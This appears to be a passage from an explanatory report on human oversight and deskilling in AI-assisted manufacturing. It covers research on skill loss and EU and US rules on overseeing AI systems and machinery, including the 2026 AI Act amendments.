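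A worker who thinks someone could get hurt should stop the machine without weighing the cost, and the plant has to make clear that nobody will blame her if she was mistaken. The plant also has to control the restart, or a line manager under pressure to meet a quota could undo her stop from his office. Before the machine runs again, somebody should have to go to it, find out why she stopped it and check that nobody is inside.

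Planted-fault tests can show whether people really have the authority to stop the line. The observers let the test run until the supervisor stops the line, rather than ending it when he notices the fault, and record the time of each step. If he notices within a minute but then spends six minutes trying to reach the shift manager, the plant has to change its rules, and training him to notice faster would be a waste of money.

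## What happens to workers' skills

A planted-fault test shows whether the supervisor can catch a fault today. His ability to catch one in ten years, and his successor's ability to catch one at all, depend largely on practice. A worker may lose a skill after a machine takes over the task, a loss researchers call deskilling. A newcomer who starts after the machine arrives may never acquire the skill. Both may also learn new skills, such as programming a robot arm, diagnosing faults or judging an AI model's output. A short refresher may bring back what an experienced inspector has forgotten, but it won't be enough for someone who never learned to inspect without help.

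### The ironies of automation

The classic account of the problem is *Ironies of Automation* (1983), by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge. It deals mainly with process plants, where operators control continuous flows of material. Designers often regard operators as unreliable, so they automate whatever they can and leave operators the rest, usually watching the system and taking over when it fails. Taking over requires skill, which operators maintain through practice, but automation removes most chances to practise. Bainbridge concludes that the most successful systems, which rarely need anyone to step in, may need the greatest investment in training.

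Her argument has several premises, and the evidence for some is better than for others.

**Manual skill fades without use.** Bainbridge argues that an operator who has only watched for years may control the process like a beginner, who overshoots and corrects when changing a setting, so the process swings around the target. An experienced operator makes few adjustments, and the process moves smoothly to its new level. The lumberjack effect fits this argument, but most participants in the experiments on it were students who had little time to forget anything, so the results do not show that skills fade over years. To find out whether they do, a factory would have to test the same operators before automation and again years later.

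**People learn a process by working with it.** Bainbridge writes that people who learn about a process only in a classroom will not understand or remember much of it. Consistent with this, factory workers in the Siemens inspection experiment overruled more of the model's few mistakes than people recruited online, who saw the same boards and heatmaps.

**An operator needs to know the current state of the process.** Operators of manually controlled plants may arrive 15 to 30 minutes before they take over, to get a feel for the process. The paste printer's supervisor has only ten minutes between the alarm and the first bad board. There is some experimental evidence that situation awareness tends to fall as machines do more.

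**Taking over is harder than ordinary control** because something has already gone wrong. By the time a blocked stencil sets off the printer's alarm, the software has made the usual correction, and the supervisor has to work out why it failed.

**Later generations will lack the skills of the first.** Bainbridge observed that former manual operators were monitoring the automated systems of her day, which were "riding on their skills". Most of the Siemens workers were long-serving and had probably learned to inspect boards without AI. If their successors performed like the online participants, they would make about 52 wrong decisions per 1,000 boards when working with the model, compared with 14 for the present workers with the model and 25 for the model alone. This assumption is pessimistic, because a plant would train its recruits for longer than the researchers trained people online. But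 it shows how a station could go from being more accurate than the model alone to being less accurate, without any change in the software.

The argument matters less where nobody needs the old skill. Bainbridge recommends an automatic shutdown where stopping is simple and cheap. If a plant can hold its boards for a day while a technician repairs the camera, it may not need a full team that can inspect without AI, though it would still need people who can tell when the model is wrong.

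### Learning a task with AI help

It is easier to test whether newcomers learn a job while AI does part of it than whether workers gradually lose skills. In *Practice With Less AI Makes Perfect*, Passalacqua, Pellerin and colleagues (2024) tested newcomers' learning at a learning factory in Aix-en-Provence, France. They copied a job from a snowshoe factory, where each worker adds a part and checks the earlier work in about 20 seconds.

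The researchers recruited 102 students, who played the last worker on the line. Each student received 30 nearly finished snowshoes, six of which contained an error, and had to find the errors and finish assembling the sound ones. They trained in one of three ways:

- Without AI, the student made every decision.
- With partial automation, the AI suggested an answer and the student decided. It missed one of the six errors and raised no false alarms.
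- With full automation, the AI decided and was always right.

The researchers then removed the AI and gave the students another 30 snowshoes, with the same six errors in a different order. Students who had trained with full automation made significantly more mistakes than those who had trained with partial automation (p = 0.022). The fully automated group also did worse than students who had trained without AI, but this difference was not quite significant (p = 0.052). The groups did not differ significantly in speed. All the students had known from the start that they would lose the AI, so those in the fully automated group had a reason to learn the errors for themselves.

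The result supports Bainbridge's premise that knowledge comes from use, but the evidence is weaker than the number of students suggests. The experiment was part of a larger one with nine conditions, and the reported statistics imply that only about 33 students took part in the comparison without AI, or roughly 11 per group. The two AI systems also differed in reliability, not only in who decided. The partial system made a mistake, and the students knew that it could, which gave them a reason to look at each snowshoe. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to test a suggesting AI that is always right and a deciding AI that sometimes errs.

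Despite the paper's title, students who trained with partial automation learned to find errors only about as well as those who practiced without AI, though the groups were too small to rule out a moderate difference. Students with partial automation felt more autonomy during training than those with full automation, and found the training more meaningful. The researchers also concluded that these students were more engaged, based mainly on their more even movements. That is weak evidence, since inspecting a snowshoe requires different movements from following instructions on a screen.

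A manager who compares the two systems only while they work might choose full automation. *Human-centered AI for industry 5.0 (HUMAI5.0)* (Passalacqua, Cabour and colleagues, 2024) reports a pilot with nine students in which both systems improved speed and error detection compared with manual work, with no difference between them. Full automation also produced the lowest mental workload. The pilot is far too small to settle which system is better, but it illustrates why a plant may not notice that workers have learned less until the AI is unavailable.

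AI help can also reduce how much people practise. INSEAD Knowledge, a business school's magazine, reports a study in which students who could ask an AI for help whenever they wanted learned less and practised less. A plant that trains recruits with an AI assistant should therefore record how many boards the recruits judge without its help, as well as how many they get right.

### A comparison with colonoscopy

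Doctors who search the bowel for growths do work similar to factory inspection, and hospitals record their results. AI systems mark suspected growths on the doctor's screen. Two studies measured how well doctors detected growths without AI, before and after they had worked with it.

| Doctors and measure | Before AI | With AI | Later, without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, 19 experienced doctors: examinations that found an adenoma, a growth that can become cancer | 28.4% | not compared | 22.4% |
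| Norway, six experienced doctors: examinations that found a growth of at least 5 mm | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, seven less experienced doctors: same measure | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared 1,443 examinations done without AI in Poland, some in the three months before AI was introduced and the rest in the three months after. The doctors had an average of 27.6 years of experience. The share of examinations that found at least one adenoma fell by six percentage points, and the fall remained significant after adjustment for the patients' age and sex. The study was not randomised, so a change in the season, the workload or the patients could still explain part of the fall. The number of advanced adenomas found per examination barely changed.

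The Norwegian trial found no lasting gain or loss of skill. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed the same 13 doctors before, during and after AI use, over 5,013 examinations. Less experienced doctors found more growths while they had the AI. Once the researchers accounted for who had done each examination, the odds of finding a growth in the last phase were almost the same as at the start. This adjustment mattered because three doctors with low initial rates did few examinations in the last phase, which could make the later rate of 36.3% look like a partial gain in skill. The trial had too few doctors to rule out a modest loss or gain.

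The studies also tested different situations. The Polish doctors switched between days with AI and days without it, while the Norwegian doctors stopped using it altogether. The Polish doctors may therefore have detected fewer adenomas because they looked less carefully on days without AI, even if they could still recognise adenomas as well as before. An inspector whose AI score disappears for an afternoon is in a similar position to the Polish doctors.

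The letter *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026) describes a third study, from Japan, in which unaided detection kept improving over three years of AI use. It questions whether this improved care, because detecting more tiny growths may not prevent more cancers. For the same reason, a plant that tests its inspectors without AI should report dangerous faults separately from cosmetic ones.

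The studies are a reason to test for skill loss, but not to assume it. Factory inspectors may also differ from these doctors, who had all done at least 100 examinations before the studies began. The studies provide little evidence about people who have used AI since their first day of training.

### New skills and who gains them

Robots and AI can also make jobs more skilled. Passalacqua and colleagues list what researchers expect workers in automated factories to need, including deeper knowledge of the process, fault diagnosis and a willingness to keep learning. These expectations concern what jobs will require and don't show that workers have acquired the skills.

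Whether an assembler gains skills from working with a robot arm depends on how the plant divides the work. If she learns to program a new handover position, within limits the integrator has tested, her job becomes more varied. If only a visiting technician may change the program, he gains that skill, and her job becomes more monotonous because she repeats the same 12-second cycle and no longer fetches the parts.

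Judging AI output is a new skill, but it depends on knowing the work itself, so a course on the strengths and weaknesses of AI can't replace experience. An inspector of circuit boards can learn that the camera's AI model often errs on boards with a dark coating, but he also has to recognise a cracked solder joint to know whether the model has erred this time.

The evidence on which groups gain is thin, partly because researchers have studied the technology much more than the workers. *Human-centered AI for industry 5.0* describes a review of 4,885 publications on digital manufacturing, of which only 36 focused on human factors. Pietrantoni, Favilla and colleagues (2024) surveyed 31 technical experts in nine European countries for *Integrating collaborative robots in manufacturing, logistics, and agriculture*. The experts were generally positive about cobots but raised concerns about retraining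 and the transition to new jobs. Their answers can't show how assembly workers experience the change, and technical experts are among the people most likely to benefit from it.

A little evidence comes from workers and other users. Pietrantoni and colleagues cite a study in which people preferred a robot that helped when needed to one that always intervened or one that stayed back, especially in terms of autonomy and job security. In the small workplace study of task sharing, workers felt more competent when they decided who did what, but that does not show they learned anything. In Norway, the less experienced doctors gained most while the AI was on but did not keep the gain. If factories follow this pattern, AI will help newcomers produce good work sooner without necessarily making them more skilled.

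Skill also affects a worker's status. Bainbridge knew of a plant where managers had to be present on the night shift to stop operators from switching the process to manual. She also describes workers who insisted on high pay after automation had reduced their job to monitoring, because pay was the last sign of their former status. Such workers may still resent the new job if the plant offers them only a wage guarantee.

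### How well the remedies work

**Unaided practice** has the best support, at least for newcomers. In the snowshoe experiment, students who trained without AI later found errors about as well as those who trained with partial automation, so a plant can safely begin with unaided training. For experienced workers, Bainbridge suggests a short period of manual control in each shift or, if that is impractical, practice on a simulator. A simple simulator can teach how a process behaves, but learning fast reactions requires a realistic one. Since nobody can simulate unknown faults, she recommends teaching general problem-solving strategies rather than specific responses.

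Turning off the AI for part of the week may not be enough to preserve workers' skills. After the Polish clinics introduced AI, doctors still did almost half of the examinations in the study without it, but their unaided detection fell. If AI caused this decline, regular unaided work did not prevent it.

The quality of the practice probably matters too. At one board every 15 seconds and one defect in 300 boards, an inspector working unaided checks 240 boards an hour, which contain on average less than one defect. If he misses a defect, he may never find out. A practice set of 30 boards with six known faults takes two and a half minutes at five seconds a board, and he can see at once what he missed. Faults can be much more common in the practice set than in production because the aim is to learn what they look like, whereas a planted-fault test has to measure attention under normal conditions.

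**Deciding before seeing the AI's answer** makes inspectors form their own judgement, which they can then compare with the model's. Budzyń and colleagues mention such techniques as a possible way to limit deskilling but did not test any. The snowshoe experiment suggests that people can also learn when they see the AI's answer first, if they have a reason to check it. INSEAD Knowledge recommends a compromise in which the AI signals that a decision is important without giving the answer.

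The main drawback is the extra time. Judging every board first would roughly double the inspector's work, but judging a random tenth of 1,000 boards would take only about eight minutes. The plant would also get a continuous record of how well he does without help. The sample has to be random, because if he judges only the easy boards first, he will practise what he already knows.

**Job rotation** has weaker support as a way to preserve skill, because the case for it rests more on reasoning than on trials. Moving workers between stations can add variety and spread physical strain, but it preserves a skill only if one of the stations still requires it. If every inspection station shows an AI score, an inspector can rotate through all of them without ever judging a board alone. To prevent this, the plant would have to keep at least one station without AI or give each inspector a regular turn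 with the practice boards.

**Worker participation in design** can reveal problems that engineers would otherwise miss. For *Multidisciplinary Perspectives on Ethical AI-Enabled Human-Robot Interaction in Manufacturing*, Bathaeijavareshk, Eimontaite and colleagues held workshops and interviews about AI-enabled robots for handling powder in beverage production. The discussions revealed problems with physical strain and airborne dust, and the researchers recommended adaptive robots and sensors in response. Privacy concerns and a need for training in new roles also came up.

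*Human-centered AI for industry 5.0* describes an aircraft maintenance project in which earlier inspection systems had failed because their diagnoses did not match the inspectors'. The project's leaders then had researchers study in detail how inspectors worked before the next system was designed. Such a study can identify which judgements require experience and should stay with people, and which searches are only tedious.

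These projects show that workers know things designers need, but they did not measure whether participation preserves skill. Participation may even reduce skill, because workers could reasonably ask the plant to automate a tiring task that also keeps them in practice. A plant should therefore discuss with workers which skills it will need when the AI fails, and pay for practice time if the new design removes the daily use of those skills. It can then test people without AI before the system arrives and once a year afterwards, keeping newcomers' results separate so that experienced workers' scores do not hide how little the newcomers are learning.

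## What the rules require of human oversight

A plant usually decides for itself whether to pay for practice time and planted-fault tests. European law requires some employers to put a competent person in charge of an AI system, but that duty doesn't cover most of the systems at the imaginary electronics plant. The main law, the European Union's AI Act of 2024, already applies in part and will take full effect in 2028, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025).

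The Act's strictest duties concern high-risk systems. A system can be high-risk because it is a safety component of certain regulated products, such as lifts, or because Annex III of the Act lists its use. The provider, usually the company that develops the system, is responsible for its design, while the deployer, normally the employer in a factory, is responsible for how people use it.

### What an overseer must be able to do

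Suppose the plant buys software that assigns assemblers to stations based on how fast and accurately each has worked before, and the shift manager oversees it. Annex III covers this use. Article 14, reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), requires the provider to build the software so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The design has to enable the manager to do five things.

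| Ability under Article 14 | Example for the shift manager |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's capacities and limits, and watch for anomalies | She knows that the software has little data on recent recruits |
| Remain aware of automation bias | She knows that people tend to accept such proposals without checking |
| Interpret the output correctly | She knows that a low score may reflect a slow station, not a slow worker |
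| Disregard, override or reverse the output | She moves an assembler with a sore shoulder to a lighter job |
| Intervene, or stop the system safely | She turns the software off and assigns the stations herself |

The provider must also supply instructions that state how accurate the system is, which known circumstances could reduce its accuracy, and how people should oversee it. The manager can use these instructions to decide which proposals to check first.

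The requirement on automation bias is weak because it covers only awareness. Parasuraman and Manzey found that training and instructions do not prevent the bias. A provider who adds an on-screen warning may meet the article's wording without making the manager any more likely to notice a bad proposal.

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires the employer to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". The employer must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system and keep its automatic logs for at least six months. If the employer has reason to think the system presents a risk even when people use it as instructed, it must suspend use and inform the provider and the authorities. It must also tell the affected workers and their representatives before introducing the system.

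The article does not mention time, though "support" could reasonably include it. If 60 assemblers change stations four times a shift, the software makes 240 proposals. Checking each for 30 seconds takes two hours. A manager with only 20 minutes has five seconds for each, hardly enough to read the name and the station. Employers may organise their own resources, so there is no minimum number of overseers or minimum time for checking.

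The rules also set no minimum score for the overseer. Providers must test a high-risk system against measures and thresholds set in advance and declare its accuracy, but nobody has to report what share of the system's errors the overseer catches. An employer could have all the required documents even if the manager approves every bad proposal. An authority could argue that such oversight is not effective, but it would need evidence, and one of the few ways to get it is to plant faults and see whether the overseer catches them.

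### Software that allocates tasks or monitors workers

The high-risk duties for Annex III uses start on 2 December 2027. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them from 2 August 2026 because technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

The employment entry in Annex III covers AI that allocates tasks based on individual behaviour or personal traits, and AI that monitors and evaluates workers' performance and behaviour. Software that sends the next order to whichever station is free uses no information about individuals, so it probably falls outside the entry. A camera that scores posture is probably not high-risk if an ergonomist uses it for a day to redesign a bench, but it probably is if managers use the scores to judge individual assemblers.

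The duties may never apply to some older systems. Under the amended Article 111, a system on the market before the starting date is exempt unless its design changes significantly. The exemption covers the type and model, so a provider who lawfully sells one copy in November 2027 can keep selling the same design afterwards. A union that wants Article 26's protections for such a system would have to negotiate them.

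Since February 2025, the Act has banned AI that infers workers' emotions from biometric data, such as facial expressions, unless it serves a medical or safety purpose. The ban probably doesn't cover a robot that estimates fatigue, because the Act's introductory text treats fatigue as a physical state. It is much more likely to cover a system that estimates anxiety or trust to raise output. Member states may also adopt rules that protect workers better than the Act does.

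### How machinery left the AI Act's direct scope

Software that assigns workers to stations can produce unfair or tiring assignments, but it does not control the robot arm. A machine-learning camera system that stops the arm when it detects a person has a different legal status, which changed in 2026.

Annex I of the AI Act lists other EU product laws in two sections. The Act's high-risk duties apply directly to products in Section A, while the requirements for products in Section B have to be incorporated into the product's own law. Regulation 2026/1744, in force since 27 July 2026, moved machinery from Section A to Section B. Only a few provisions of the Act still apply directly to high-risk AI in machinery, and Articles 14 and 26 are not among them.

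The European Commission must now add requirements for high-risk AI to the Machinery Regulation through delegated acts, which are detailed rules it makes under powers given by the European Parliament and the member states. These rules must apply by 2 August 2028 and reflect the AI Act's technical requirements, including Article 14, as well as its rules on quality management, logs, monitoring after sale and reporting serious incidents.

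Article 26 is not on that list. The omission makes legal sense because the part of the Machinery Regulation that the Commission will amend covers design and construction, not how employers organise work. The EU's 1989 framework directive on workplace safety requires employers to assess risks and to train and consult workers, but it has no specific rule that a competent person must have the authority to overrule an AI system. The maker of the learned camera will therefore have to make oversight possible, while the employer's matching duty will remain more general.

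The inspector's camera belongs in neither group. The amended Act excludes AI used solely for quality control unrelated to safety, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. A provider could dispute the classification of a model that checks power supplies for faults that may cause fires. But the model probably does not count as a safety component, because it is part of the inspection machine and not of the power supply.

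| System at the plant | Main EU rules | Starting date |
|---|---|---|
| Software that assigns stations by past performance | AI Act's high-risk duties, including Articles 14 and 26 | 2 December 2027 |
| Learned camera that stops the robot arm | Machinery Regulation, with AI requirements still to come | 20 January 2027; AI requirements by 2 August 2028 |
| AI model that scores solder joints | General duty to support staff's AI literacy | Since February 2025, eased in July 2026 |
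| Paste printer that adjusts itself by a fixed rule | Machinery Regulation | 20 January 2027 |

### What the Machinery Regulation requires

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), the Machinery Regulation, will replace a 2006 directive on 20 January 2027. It applies to new machinery, so a plant does not have to replace a robot cell that was lawfully on the market before then. The manufacturer is responsible for meeting the requirements, and a plant counts as the manufacturer if it builds a cell for its own use or substantially modifies one, for example in a way that creates a new hazard and requires work on the safety controls.

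Designers must reduce discomfort, fatigue and physical and psychological stress to the minimum possible. They should avoid machine-set work rates and monitoring that requires long concentration. The principle on work rates fits the tile experiment, in which people who led the robot reported a lower workload than those who followed it, and the principle on monitoring fits the evidence that people cannot watch for rare faults for hours. Neither principle is a ban. If the state of the art does not allow a designer to meet a requirement fully, the machine must come as close to it as possible.

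The manufacturer must protect people from dangerous contact with the machine and from the stress of working with it, and must adapt that protection to whether they only share a space with the machine or interact with it. A machine designed to work with varying levels of autonomy should, where relevant, communicate what it is going to do and why. A robot arm that meets the contact limits in ISO 10218 may therefore still need changes if its sudden movements frighten the assembler.

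The rules also cover control systems whose behaviour can change through learning. The risk assessment must include changes that the manufacturer can foresee and intends. The machine must not act outside its defined task and movement space, and it must be possible to correct it at all times. Safety software in such a machine must record data about its decisions, and the data must remain available for a year. These records are meant to prove compliance if an authority asks for them, so this provision gives an injured worker no right to see them.

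**Independent assessment.** Manufacturers can assess the conformity of most machinery themselves. According to the European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products*, an independent body must assess six categories. Two of them concern safety functions with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches". Conventional scanners that detect people are on a less strict list, and their manufacturers can generally avoid an outside assessment by following suitable official standards.

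The regulation does not define "self-evolving". The term clearly covers a camera that keeps learning at the plant, but it is less clear whether it covers a network that the manufacturer trained on pictures and that stays fixed after sale. A narrow reading could exempt a fixed network from independent assessment. It might also keep the network out of the AI Act's high-risk category, because the Act's product route to that category depends partly on whether the product needs such an assessment.

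In their *Request for postponement of the application of cybersecurity and AI-related provisions* (2025), industry associations expressed concern that people would interpret the provisions differently. According to the European Trade Union Confederation, which opposed the delay, the associations asked to postpone independent assessment of AI safety functions until at least 24 months after official guidance had settled the topic. The July 2026 amendments did not include this delay, and in August EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) still gave 20 January 2027 as the starting date.

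The rules for driverless vehicles and other autonomous mobile machines describe a human supervisor who receives information remotely and can stop or start the machine or move it to a safe position. The machine must alert the supervisor when a dangerous situation requires intervention, and it must be unable to run when the supervisory function is off. Its control system must still perform the safety functions by itself. Under the regulation, as under ISO 13850, an emergency stop is only a backup.

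Many details depend on technical standards that are still to come. *Signed, sealed, delivered*, published by the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC, reports that the official request for these standards covers psychological stress, cognitive workload and self-evolving safety functions. Until AI standards exist under the Machinery Regulation, manufacturers can use those written for the AI Act.

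### The dispute over the 2026 change

Trade unions see a gap in protection. In *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers*, Ståhl and Romani (2026) describe a forklift whose AI brake fails to recognise a colleague stepping out from behind boxes. The driver brakes just in time, but there is no record of whether the sensors, the training data or the model failed. The two ETUC officials argue that standards can explain how to meet a legal requirement but cannot create one, and that nobody yet knows how fully the Commission will transfer the AI Act's safeguards.

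industriAll Europe, which represents workers in mining, manufacturing and energy, expects fragmented enforcement. It points out that negotiators had already cut the categories needing independent assessment from 25 to six when they wrote the Machinery Regulation. Before the final deal, industriAll Europe's *Urgent concerns regarding the Digital AI Omnibus* (2026) asked whether the law would guarantee that protection did not fall, and whether the Commission had assessed the effect on workers' safety.

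Machinery makers argue that a company should not have to prove twice that the same machine is safe. VDMA, the German machinery association, called for an end to "burdensome double regulation", according to plasticportal.eu's *VDMA calls on the EU to reduce bureaucracy*. The legislators also cited possible overlap as their reason and wrote that the new rules must ensure a level of protection consistent with the AI Act.

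Estimates of the savings differ widely. DIGITALEUROPE's *AI omnibus* (2026) puts the duplicate costs for a typical small or medium-sized company at up to €600,000 in the first year. *Q&A zur industriellen KI und Merger im AI Omnibus* (2026), from ZVEI, the German electrical industry's association, cites a Commission estimate of €23,850 to €40,400 in extra costs where companies can use systems such as risk management. ZVEI believes the true figure is higher. The two estimates may count different things, and DIGITALEUROPE's maximum is roughly 15 to 25 times the Commission's figure, so they don't settle how heavy the burden was.

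The unions have a good argument that lawmakers could have avoided duplication without removing machinery from Section A. The AI Act already allowed manufacturers to combine its risk and quality checks with those under other product laws. Even VDMA warned during the negotiations that a halfway solution could create more confusion than it removed, and said it would rather keep the original provisions than accept one.

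The extra year in the claimed gap until 2028 comes from the postponement of the high-risk duties for AI in products, not from machinery's move to Section B. Those duties had not started when the law changed. They were originally due by August 2027, and the legislators postponed them to 2 August 2028 for products in Section A as well. If the delegated acts are complete and on time, machinery manufacturers will face equivalent duties no later than manufacturers of Section A products.

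The Machinery Regulation lacks the Act's rules on training data and declared accuracy, but it does restrict self-evolving machines and require records of their safety decisions. Ståhl and Romani therefore also overstate the case when they write that it has no equivalent AI-specific obligations. The records could help an authority investigate the forklift if its AI counts as self-evolving, but the driver and the safety representative could not demand them under that rule.

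The most serious weakness is that the amended law sets a deadline for the Commission but does not return machinery to the AI Act's direct scope if the Commission misses it. The promise of "consistent" protection also falls short of the firm guarantee the unions wanted, because the Commission decides which requirements are relevant and how to adapt them.

*The AI Omnibus*, by AlgorithmWatch, a group that campaigns on the social effects of automated decisions, objects more broadly that AI in machinery can affect work pace, task allocation and monitoring, and that machinery law was not designed for all of these effects. The Machinery Regulation does cover pace and psychological stress, and AI that allocates tasks by individual behaviour remains under Annex III. But the amended Act does not clearly settle how the two sets of rules apply to a single system that both detects people for safety and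 rates each assembler's speed, as a robot controller might. According to industriAll Europe, the ETUC wants a separate law on AI at work through the planned Quality Jobs Act, which could cover employers' duties in such cases.

### The United States

No US federal rule for factories matches Article 14. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) has rules on machine guards and lockout but no standard specifically for robots. For other hazards it relies on the general duty clause of a 1970 law, which requires employers to keep workplaces free of recognised hazards likely to cause death or serious physical harm.

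To use the clause, OSHA has to show that workers were exposed to such a hazard, that the employer or its industry recognised it, and that a feasible remedy existed. A robot arm that can crush an assembler easily fits this description. The clause does not cover an inspector's failure to spot a cracked solder joint, because it protects employees and not the plant's customers. Strain from a fast pace can qualify if it is serious enough. In 2023, OSHA used the clause to cite Amazon for ergonomic hazards at several warehouses.

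Voluntary standards fill in much of the detail. R15.06-2025 covers industrial robots, and the R15.08 series covers industrial mobile robots. Earlier parts of that series are for manufacturers and integrators, while ANSI/A3 R15.08-3-2026 is for the companies that use the robots. Ignoring a voluntary standard does not by itself break the law, but after an accident OSHA can cite the standard as evidence that the industry knew about the hazard and had a remedy.

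The EU and American systems leave different gaps. The EU's Machinery Regulation sets detailed, binding requirements for manufacturers but covers little of daily use. The American user standard is written for employers, who control training, traffic routes and maintenance, but it is voluntary. Neither requires employers to measure how often supervisors catch a machine's errors.

OSHA fines employers, not workers, but an employer can defend itself by proving that it had a suitable safety rule, taught it, checked for violations and enforced it, and that the worker broke it anyway. If a worker reached into a running robot cell, the outcome may depend on whether the plant enforced its lockout rule or tolerated shortcuts when the line fell behind.

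### When the overseer takes the blame

When a complex automated system fails, the nearest human operator may take the blame, even if they had little control over what happened. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish named this danger after the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the people inside. An operator who takes the blame protects the reputation of the system and its makers. Her examples include the Three Mile Island nuclear accident of 1979 and the crash of Air France flight 447 in 2009.

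The supervisor of the paste printer could easily end up in this position. Suppose the alarm sounds at 10:04, he acknowledges it at 10:05, and the line stops at 10:16, after it has produced bad boards. The log records an eleven-minute delay beside his name, but not that he needed the shift manager's permission to stop the line or that the previous 20 alarms were false. The company that set the alarm threshold and wrote the permission rule can then describe the loss as human error.

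Ståhl and Romani draw the political conclusion that responsibility must rest with those who design, manufacture and deploy the technology, not with workers. In the forklift example, this would prevent a company from advertising the AI brake while actually relying on the driver for safety.

Defenders of individual responsibility can reply that an overseer is there to affect the outcome. If she ignores a clear warning when she has enough time and the power to stop the machine, it is reasonable to hold her partly responsible. A rule that overseers are never to blame could also give managers a reason to take away the overseers' authority, because few companies will let someone stop production without having to answer for the decision.

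The death of a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018 illustrates both arguments. An Uber test car driving itself hit a woman crossing the road. The safety driver had a real chance to prevent the death, but the company had given her a monitoring task at which people predictably fail. Federal investigators found that she had been looking at her phone and would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity if she had been paying attention. They also faulted Uber for overseeing its drivers poorly and doing too little to prevent complacency. Prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against Uber, while the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

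Articles 14 and 26 partly address Elish's concern because they assign duties to the provider and the employer before anything goes wrong. If the shift manager had five seconds per proposal and no authority to reject one, the employer will struggle to show that it gave her the necessary support. The articles address the concern less well for machinery, because the duties in Article 26 do not have to carry over to it.

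A plant's own test results can help assign responsibility more fairly. If trained supervisors catch only 60% of planted faults of a certain kind, missing such a fault is weak evidence against the person on duty, and the employer should change the station. If they catch nearly all of them, and the supervisor who missed one had left his post without telling anyone, his conduct is a much better explanation. The plant has to collect these results before an accident, because afterwards everyone knows which warning mattered.
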